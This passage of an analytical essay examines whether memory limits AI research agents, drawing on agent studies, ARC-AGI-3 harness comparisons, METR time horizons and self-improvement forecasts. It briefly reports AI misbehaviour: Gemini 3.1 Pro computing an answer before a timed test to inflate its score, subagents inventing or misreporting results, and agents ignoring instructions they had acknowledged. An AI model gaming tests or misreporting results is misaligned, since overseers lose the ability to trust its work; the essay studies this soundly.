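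Whether the system gets stuck depends on how much ability each improvement requires compared with what the system already has. Suppose its research ability is 10 on some scale. One improvement to its memory requires an ability of 8 to discover and raises the system's ability to 12. The next requires 11 and raises it to 16, and a third requires 15. The system can make all three discoveries, although the third was out of reach at the start. If the only useful improvement required 15 from the beginning, the system would stay at 10 however long it ran.

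ALMA and MemPro show that memory software can be improved in small steps. A new training method that lets a system learn as efficiently as a person could be a much larger step. A system that couldn't make that step alone would not necessarily be stuck, because more computing power or a larger model could raise its ability without any improvement in memory. People can also help it make the step. Forethought expects them to keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data, even after AI systems match them overall. To do this, they would have to keep up with methods that AI systems invented.

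Memory research is also difficult because long-term memory takes a long time to test. A direct test of whether a design still helps after a month requires an agent to work with it for a month. Replaying old logs is much faster. The Reglos developers wrote 200 users' histories, about 6.4 million tokens in total, into memory in six hours. At that rate, replaying the running example's month of logs would take less than four hours, and the test could show whether a search during experiment 180 would find the jump in experiment 12.

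A replay cannot show what the agent would have done differently with the new memory, such as which experiments it would have run next. That requires running the agent with the new memory from the start. Xiong and colleagues wanted ALMA to improve its designs while the agent was using them, but each design would have needed more games than they could run.

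## Is memory what holds back AI research agents today?

Several groups have recorded how AI agents fail at research. In the best-documented cases, the worst mistakes came from agents that had the relevant information and used it badly. There is also some sign of the failures one would expect if memory were the main limit, such as repeating failed experiments, losing earlier results or forgetting instructions.

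### Two rejected papers

The most detailed record is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control separate traits of its personality. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is losing accuracy because the data has changed. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups.

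Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPUs, and access to the web. The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments, though people had to fix one bug in the harness.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. After all six of its approaches failed, the detector agent had concluded that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

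Both agents gave up on alternatives very early. The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods, but it got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent dismissed all six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Neither agent spent as much as half of its $3,000 budget.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the agents' failures to poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, not abandoning bad approaches, poor use of time and money, and gradual drift away from instructions. The study covered only two projects. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft either.

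### Did the agents forget?

Forgetting may explain some of the drift from instructions. The agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to "context rot during compaction", in which instructions lose their effect as the harness condenses the history.

They also repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a harness that had the model read a file at every turn containing nearly all the instructions. The agent still ran experiments that were too small, made no original contribution, and submitted a draft with badly formatted figures. So an agent can do poor research even when it has just read those instructions, although it is unclear whether this one broke the same rules as the others.

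The bug in the harness accidentally tested the effect of lost context by forcing the agent to restart 14 times in the detector project and five times in the personality project. Each time, the agent lost its context and had to resume from its files and a short summary of the error. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, because the two papers failed in the same ways. But the project with more restarts also got the lower score, and two projects on different questions can't show whether the restarts mattered.

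The AI reviews are better evidence. They contained many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised. The last review of the detector paper included essentially Nguyen's objection, that six failed tests did not establish that the approach had no advantage. The agents had such criticism in their contexts and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Starting again with no memory of the failed approaches might even have helped the agents. They could create subagents with an empty context, but they rarely used them for this. Some of Kirgis's co-authors think the agents became locked into their early beliefs. If so, remembering those beliefs better would not have helped.

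### What happens when an agent loses its memory

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory directly in *Beyond Final Scores*. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as improving a small model or speeding up GPU code, and allowed 2 to 12 hours per task. Scores ran from 0 to 1, based on the starting version and an expert's solution.

Near the middle of a run, they split it in two. One agent continued normally. The other started afresh with the same code, but without the earlier conversation, the notes or the comments in the code. They then compared the next version that each agent saved:

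gain from experience = score with experience − score without it.

Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, gained 0.036 from its experience, while LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models, gained 0.145. On average, Kimi-K2.7-Code did slightly worse with its experience, although it did better on 17 tasks and worse on 10.

For comparison, the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in their average final scores. So losing everything except the code lowered the best model's score by a fairly small amount, and ordinary compaction discards much less. But the code preserved most of what had worked, and at the midpoint of these runs an agent had at most about six hours of experience to lose. The agent in the running example would lose two weeks of experience, including many failed experiments that the code doesn't record.

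Li and colleagues also had each model write down lessons from one task and use those lessons on other tasks. The average score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose by 0.093, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Opus 4.7 hardly changed. On one task it spent six rounds applying a trick from an earlier task, storing answers for reuse, although most of the new inputs were unique. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to compute an answer before the timed test and return it during the test, which raised its score on that task without making the program faster.

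In this study, written lessons worked better than access to all the files from the earlier task. In *Continual Learning Bench*, however, raw history did at least as well as the memory systems. The results may differ because the files in this study came from a different task, so more of their contents were irrelevant.

### Where agents lose points

Li and colleagues also scored separate parts of the research process. The models scored between 0.880 and 0.967 on execution, which is roughly how often an agent's changes ran and gave correct results. They scored between 0.473 and 0.612 on framing, which measures how good a solution the agent found and how early. The two scores are not directly comparable, because a good framing score also requires good execution. Still, they fit the pattern in the two rejected papers, where the agents could implement almost any idea but often chose the wrong one.

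Agents also lost some of their own progress. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final versions retained only 80% of its best score, while the other six models retained at least 93%. The better version should still have been available, because the agents were told to save a version after every round, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the loss. The agent either did not check which version was best or did not go back to it.

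Prompting an agent to change direction can improve its results even when the prompt gives it no new information about the task. After every five saved versions, a modified harness prompted LongCat-2.0 to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. On one task, the agent then switched from refining Python code to writing in C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

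In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had to improve the training algorithms in ten research codebases. They had four hours to write code and twelve hours to run it. On a scale where the existing algorithm scored 0.1 and the best possible result scored 1.0, the average score was 0.166 and the best system reached 0.250.

Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 did not change the learning algorithm. These scored 0.126 on average, compared with 0.226 for the rest. When agents reasoned for longer, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. More reasoning seems to lead agents to more promising changes, though even an average of 0.196 is only about a tenth of the way from the existing algorithm's result to the best possible one.

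Truly new ideas are even rarer. Li and colleagues took each model's best of three attempts at each task and found that only three of these 252 solutions went clearly beyond established methods.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have evidence from much larger research projects, but they choose what to measure and publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that this claim is based on OpenAI's own metrics. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, gives similar figures for Claude.

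| Measure | Figure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Help on longer tasks, OpenAI | Over half | Successful tasks with at least one human intervention, among those that would take a person an estimated 4–8 hours |
| Agent working time, OpenAI | 3.1 days | Total agent running time for each day of human work, in 8-hour days |
| Code written by Claude, Anthropic | Over 80% | Share of lines merged into the company's codebase in May 2026 |
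| Success on the most open-ended tasks, Anthropic | 76% | Sessions in which Claude clearly succeeded without correction, as judged by another Claude |
| Better next step, Anthropic | 64% | Cases where a Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's |

The earlier figure that Claude "leads" 26% of model research and development comes from Anthropic's September R&D Automation Index. Leading means completing most of a task under supervision, so the figure can include tasks that a person chose.

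OpenAI's intervention rate covers six months of use. An automated classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI does not report why people intervened. They may have reminded the agent of something it had lost, supplied a fact that nobody had written down, or corrected a bad plan. The rate is evidence that agents still need people on longer tasks, but it can't be used to estimate how often memory is the reason.

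Some of the companies' other evidence suggests that agents cope quite well with unfamiliar material. OpenAI reports that agents are very good at troubleshooting its internal research systems. Attendance fell at sessions that several teams held to help researchers with such problems, and one team stopped holding them. Public text contains little about private systems, so the agents probably learn what they need by reading code and documents. This fits Amodei's view that unfamiliarity with a codebase is a minor complaint. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic notes that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in mind.

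The test of next steps comes closest to measuring research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice during a session with Claude, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. The success rate rose from 51% for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 to 64% for its best model in April 2026. But at 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, a judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. In those cases, the researcher may have had better judgement or known something from outside the session.

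Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names memory as a bottleneck, but neither reports measuring forgetting. Anthropic says its models still fall short mainly in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It also says human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code so quickly. OpenAI says planning accounts for a minimal share of the text its agents produce. Plans are short, however, so this share alone is weak evidence of who makes them.

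Both companies say computing power limits research. In one week in August, new security rules cut the number of GPUs OpenAI used for one kind of experiment with its Astra models by 59.2%. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which suggests that researchers had other experiments worth running. Computing power can limit a whole laboratory even when an individual agent doesn't use its full share. The agents in the two rejected projects left more than half of their model budgets unspent.

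### Sorting the failures

Many of these failures have more than one plausible cause.

| Most likely cause | Example | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or missing information | Agents ignored rules they had acknowledged early in the project | They still had the rules but gave them little weight |
| Poor choice of direction | An agent planned to compare three methods but settled on the first after five hours | It lost track of its plan |
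| Weak checking of results | An agent treated six failed approaches as proof that none could work | It had to submit a paper and had nothing better to report |
| Shortage of compute | The GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea | It budgeted badly |

The agents were better at checking facts than conclusions. In the Opus 4.8 projects, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught all five. It was much worse at noticing when accurate results did not support its argument.

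Poor judgement seems to have done the most damage, but sorting failures this way probably undercounts those caused by memory. In experiment 180 of the running example, the agent rejects a good optimiser after one bad run. Someone reading the log would probably call this poor judgement, because an ordinary log does not show that a note is missing, as the Recuris tests showed. An agent that repeats a failed idea may have forgotten the first attempt, or may remember it and think a small change will help.

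Large collections of labelled failures do not remove this uncertainty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in MAST, one such collection, a language model labelled the 1,642 records. Three people had agreed closely on the labels, but had compared them on only 15 records. A failure may also have no single cause.

Some failure labels describe a symptom without identifying its cause. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that agents often fail to sustain progress, to verify that they have finished, or to complete long tasks within budget. Runs averaged 88.9 minutes against a 90-minute limit, so some agents may simply have run out of time.

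Agents' performance over longer periods is just as ambiguous. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that on RE-Bench, an older set of AI research tasks, agents scored four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when given 32 hours. The agents may have forgotten their earlier work, or they may have remembered all of it and run out of good ideas.

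Memory probably matters more once a job no longer fits in the context window. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents run a company for a year in a simulation, and they can keep information only by writing it in a scratchpad before the harness removes old text. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success, but it may not have caused the success, since better models may take more notes. Running a company also differs from doing AI research, though an agent running a month of experiments would face a similar limit on its context.

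### Could poor judgement be a memory problem?

Someone who agrees with Patel could accept that agents mostly fail through poor judgement and still blame memory limits. Researchers develop judgement over years of watching projects succeed and fail. A model with fixed weights does not learn from its projects this way, so it may choose badly because it lacks that experience, which a log of the current project could not supply.

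The agents' poor use of time may be an example of memory holding them back. They could check the clock and their budgets at any time, and often did. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudged how much they could do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work far more slowly. An agent that remembered how long its own earlier projects took might plan better.

Notes alone may not be enough for models to improve with experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and did not improve over 30 attempts. Models' judgement may also improve without their learning as they work. The scores of Anthropic's models for choosing the next step rose by 13 points in five months as the company released new models, although a Claude model did the scoring and the test covered only moments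 when people had chosen badly.

Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by repeating one of the rejected projects and giving the agent the original authors' notes on everything that had failed, but not their solution. If the agent then wrote a much better paper, missing experience was probably part of the problem. If it still settled on the first method after five hours, more memory of this kind would not be enough.

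## How does memory access change measured capability?

A benchmark score depends on both the model and what the test software, or harness, lets it remember. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The weights were the same, but the harnesses handled memory differently. Another problem is that most tests of long tasks require little knowledge from before the task begins.

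### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, also tested members of the public. Its baseline h for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

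level score = min((h/a)², 1.15).

Later levels count for more, and a cap stops fast play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. The score therefore measures how efficiently a model learns a game, as well as whether it finishes. A model that completed every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%, so Astra's two scores could differ widely even if it finished nearly the same levels.

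With ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
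|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. More reasoning hardly matters with the adapter but helps a lot with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model has to work out much of the game again at each step there. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

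With the adapter's better memory, runs also cost less at every effort setting. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. If research worked like these games, the slowdown factor k for the poorer memory would be about 3.7, but research often lacks the fixed rules and clear goals of ARC-AGI-3.

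### How much of the gap comes from memory?

The model, games and effort setting are the same in each row, so apart from chance, the gap comes from the harness. ARC Prize says the harnesses differ in how they manage context, so we can reasonably attribute most of the gap to memory in a broad sense. But the adapter adds both preserved reasoning and compaction, and ARC Prize gives no separate result for either. Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap is still 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve.

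OpenAI had run a similar comparison in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. Again, OpenAI published no score for either change alone.

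OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so the official harness both removed information and put Sol in an unfamiliar situation. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliarity. A model trained with only short notes might lose less.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of memory better by adding only a log of every action and its result to an ordinary coding agent. Without the log, the agent could still write its own notes and had a context of about 250,000 tokens. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the log raised GPT-5.5's score from 24.0% to 41.2%, and the average gain across the leading models tested was 18.0 points.

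The log was useful only if the agent could search it well. When GPT-5.5 had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%, about the same as the agent that had every tool but no log. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python raised it to 38.3%. The gains also depended on the game. In one where the agent steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% with the log and 34.2% without it. The log made little difference in games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters.

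Fox and colleagues also had agents play the dungeon game NetHack five times in a row, keeping the log from one game to the next. In the first game, the log helped GPT-5.6 only modestly. After five games, its best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, so testing only one game would have missed most of the benefit.

### Comparing models fairly

Differences in memory can change which model appears better. On the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol was ahead, at 38.3%, once it had the two memory settings. In that comparison, Sol had context features that the official harness did not use. Its score also came from the public games, while ARC Prize ranks models on a separate, semi-private set.

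François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that developers may use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness they built for the benchmark. He accepted that different settings could make comparisons between companies less equal, and wanted developers to report the settings and the cost clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses separately.

The Standard harness tests how well a model decides what to write down when it can keep only notes, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is closer to what customers use. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In the like-for-like comparison, without the extra memory, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so a better model can partly make up for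 poor memory.

### Long benchmarks that hardly test memory

A test can run for hours without depending much on what the model remembers. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through a successful attempt, a model replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long, and the agent continued from there. With summaries from twelve models, the agent finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks. With the best summaries, from Claude Opus 5, it finished 68.5%.

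The test is demanding because the agent also fails if it needs more actions than remained in the original successful attempt. The more useful result is that the timing of compaction affected web research and programming differently. When compaction came three-quarters of the way through instead of a quarter, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% in web research but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% in programming. Later in a programming task, more of the work is already in the files. At the three-quarter point, an agent with no history or summary still solved 71.9% of the programming tasks by continuing from the changed code, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original code with the same number of actions.

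This helps to explain a result that otherwise seems to conflict with *CompAct-Bench*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied how often agents compacted their context while reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models. GPT-5.4 averaged at least 15 compactions per run when it compacted at 160,000 tokens, and about two or fewer at 380,000. Its scores on reproducing papers and rebuilding programs hardly changed, nor did those of Claude Opus 4.6. The results for training small models were too variable to show whether compaction affected them. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when it compacted at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

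Salle and colleagues think compaction does little damage on these benchmarks because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and the agent's progress stays on disk. They used only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting, so they could have missed a small effect. They also found that what compaction discards depends on whether a copy exists elsewhere. The program-building tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

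Removing the model's reasoning before compaction lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43, but did not lower Opus 4.6's. The benefit of preserving reasoning therefore varies between models, so we cannot use Astra's gap on ARC-AGI-3 to predict how much another model would gain.

Two of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks involve AI research, so an agent could score well on realistic research tasks and still lose an observation it never saved to a file, such as the jump at step 3,000.

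### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 4 and 9 hours would make a 6-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

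p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives a half when t equals H. If H is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 4-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour one. The horizon describes how long a person needs, and the agent itself may take much less time.

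A model's time horizon also depends on its harness. METR first tries the model on a small set of tasks and chooses harness software that suits it, which reduces the risk that a poor harness will lower the score.

The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained to be fair to people and AI agents, neither of whom has worked on the project before. They are also precise enough for a program to score. They still require memory within the task. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where understanding each new problem requires knowing what has already been tried. But the tasks rarely require information from before they began, such as an old conversation with a colleague or a failed experiment from last month.

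### A newcomer's month and an expert's month

An employee who knows a project well can finish many tasks faster than a skilled outsider, who first has to learn how things work. METR therefore thinks its task times probably overstate how long a professional would need for equivalent work in their own job. It recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor 2 hours.

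The difference matters for longer horizons. The table takes a month of full-time work to be 160 hours and shows how the meaning of a horizon changes with how much faster we assume someone who already knows the project works.

| How much faster the experienced employee is | Their time on a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours | Horizon equal to one month of their work |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 16 hours | 160 hours |
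| 3 times | 5.3 hours | 480 hours |
| 5 times | 3.2 hours | 800 hours |
| 10 times | 1.6 hours | 1,600 hours |

If the experienced employee has a fivefold speed advantage, an AI agent with a one-month horizon would have an even chance of completing tasks that take the employee four working days. The agent would need a five-month horizon to have an even chance at tasks that take the employee a month.

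The conversion is rough, because familiarity saves far more time on some tasks than on others. The advantage should also be smaller where the project's knowledge is written down, as in Amodei's codebase example. Where the knowledge isn't written down, more time may not help a newcomer or an AI agent. In the running example, a newcomer could spend weeks without suspecting that the training text was damaged, if the only person who knew had never mentioned it.

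The measure also has too few long tasks to assess long horizons reliably. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the latest addition in its update log as of early September, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took a person 8 hours or more. So, apart from the question of experience, there is no reliable measurement of a horizon as long as a working week.

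### Experienced developers with AI tools

METR also ran the trial that Patel cited in his conversation with Amodei, in which experienced open-source developers worked with and without AI tools between February and June 2025. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports a 20% slowdown with AI.

Unwritten knowledge could account for part of that. A developer who knows why a project avoids a certain library has to explain the reason to the model or correct its work afterwards, and either could take longer than writing the code. But the 20% figure does not separate missing knowledge from other causes, such as ordinary mistakes by the models of the time. METR (2025) also worried that people would misread the trial, and considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

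The first trial's result is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. In February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers returning from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, it estimated that tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

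Both intervals include zero change, and METR considers the data unreliable because some developers and tasks dropped out of the comparison. The speedup could be much higher for those developers and tasks, so METR thinks AI probably made open-source developers faster by late 2025. It is redesigning the study.

If the change among returning developers is real, the tools became more useful to people with years of project knowledge even though the models still couldn't learn continually by updating their weights. Better models, better harnesses and more practice with the tools could all have contributed. The lack of lasting memory may still have limited the gain, but neither trial varied the tools' memory.

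### Two opposite errors

Testing a model without lasting memory can understate what a deployed system can do. Astra's 62.7% understates how it would perform in a product that preserves its reasoning, and the NetHack agents looked about equally capable until they had several games to learn from. Yu and colleagues also raised Sol's score with Recuris, without changing the model. Tests of whether a system can do dangerous work or improve itself could therefore underestimate its abilities if they use a simpler harness than its users have.

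A short, self-contained test can instead overstate how well a system would do on a long project. The test supplies the goal and the relevant facts at the start, and it ends before the system can lose track of much. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A longer context window would not necessarily remove this overstatement, because models use information less reliably as the context grows.

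Both errors can affect the same system, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Astra's 99.9% corrects for the missing memory, but it comes from games with fixed rules and a clear end, so it would be a poor estimate of Astra's success rate in a month of research.

Researchers could measure both errors by varying memory and project length in the same study. In the running example, one agent could begin at experiment 180 with only the code, a second with its own notes, and a third with the complete searchable log. They could repeat the comparison at experiment 20, when there is much less to remember. If the third agent's lead were larger at experiment 180 than at experiment 20, a short test without the log would understate what that agent could do later. If all three did worse at experiment 180 on problems of equal difficulty, a short test would overstate how well they handle a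 long project. The study would be slow, because reaching experiment 180 takes almost a month, and METR already needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model on its much shorter tasks.

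## How do forecasts of self-improvement account for memory?

Forecasts of self-improvement usually start from measured capability and estimate how much faster a more capable AI system would make research. Memory affects both the capability and the speedup, but none of the best-known models has a separate variable for it. They usually include it implicitly in another quantity, such as the share of research that AI can do. The scenario *AI 2027* instead names better memory as a breakthrough and gives it a date.

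### An economic model of the feedback loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training computation to reach the same capability. By one simple measure, the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

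Whether progress accelerates depends on how the yearly improvement in A changes as A rises. Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Let E be the elasticity of the yearly improvement in A with respect to A. As A rises, its percentage growth rate increases if E is above 1 and decreases if E is below 1. For example, if E is 1.2, doubling A multiplies the yearly improvement by 2.3, so the growth rate rises by 15% and progress accelerates. If E is 0.8, doubling A multiplies the yearly improvement by only 1.7, so the growth rate falls by 13%.

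E is the sum of two effects. One is how much existing algorithms help or hinder the search for new ones. The other is the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems find better algorithms. To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition for acceleration into a product:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

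They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Their estimates imply that doubling A raises the index by about 4.5 points. Progress therefore accelerates if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by roughly 15%.

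Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

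The result also depends heavily on the other estimates. The estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from a study of pretraining, and a newer estimate covering all stages of training is tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

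### Where memory hides in the model

Memory mainly affects the middle term of the product, which is how much research effort rises with each ECI point. A system that loses track of its experiments contributes less research than you would expect from its benchmark scores, so this term is smaller.

Memory also enters the equations in a second, less obvious place. They let A rise but never fall, which assumes that a laboratory never loses an improvement. That is reasonable for an algorithm saved as code, but less so for the knowledge of why the algorithm works or which alternatives failed. Knowledge about the jump at step 3,000 in the running example is of this kind.

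Better memory would not necessarily bring research closer to the threshold for acceleration. Suppose unlimited memory doubled the research output of every model, weak or strong. Productivity would then rise from 2 to 8 over the 16 points instead of from 1 to 4. Research would go faster, but productivity would still increase fourfold, so the gain would still be 9% per point.

Memory raises the gain per point only if stronger models benefit more from it. At 15% per point, 16 points would raise productivity about ninefold. To increase a fourfold gain to that level, better memory would have to more than double what Opus 4.8 contributes without helping Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Continual Learning Bench* and *Beyond Final Scores* found no sign of such a pattern, but their tests were short, and stronger models might benefit more from memory over a month.

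Cunningham and colleagues come closest to discussing memory when they distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so a system could accelerate AI research while still failing to learn on the job in Patel's podcast studio. Cunningham and colleagues speculate that such a system might discover algorithms that learn from few examples and update their weights while in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad.

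### The share of research that AI can do

Other growth models put more weight on how much of the work AI has taken over. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or unbounded growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. That condition implicitly depends on memory, since poor memory could delay the automation that the simulation assumes.

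In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start their forecast later, when companies deploy AI that can do all of AI research and development. They give a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of recent progress into one. Their forecast therefore assumes that memory limits have not prevented full automation. Memory can still affect the initial speed-up, which is one of the forecast's three main factors, along with the returns to further software research and the distance to the physical limits of computational efficiency.

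A simple formula illustrates how memory could change the speed-up. Suppose AI can take on a share f of research work, measured by the time people need for it, and does that share s times as fast. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If a project takes people 100 days and AI can do 80 days of that work ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days with AI, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

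| Share of work AI can do | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast | Limit, however fast AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Some of the remaining 20 days of work may depend on what people remember from earlier projects. If better memory let AI take over 15 of those days, the project would take 14.5 days and the speed-up would be 6.9. Making the AI another ten times faster, without better memory, would raise the speed-up only to 4.8. Once AI works quickly, most of the project's time is spent on work it cannot do, so a modest gain in f can raise the speed-up more than a large gain in s.

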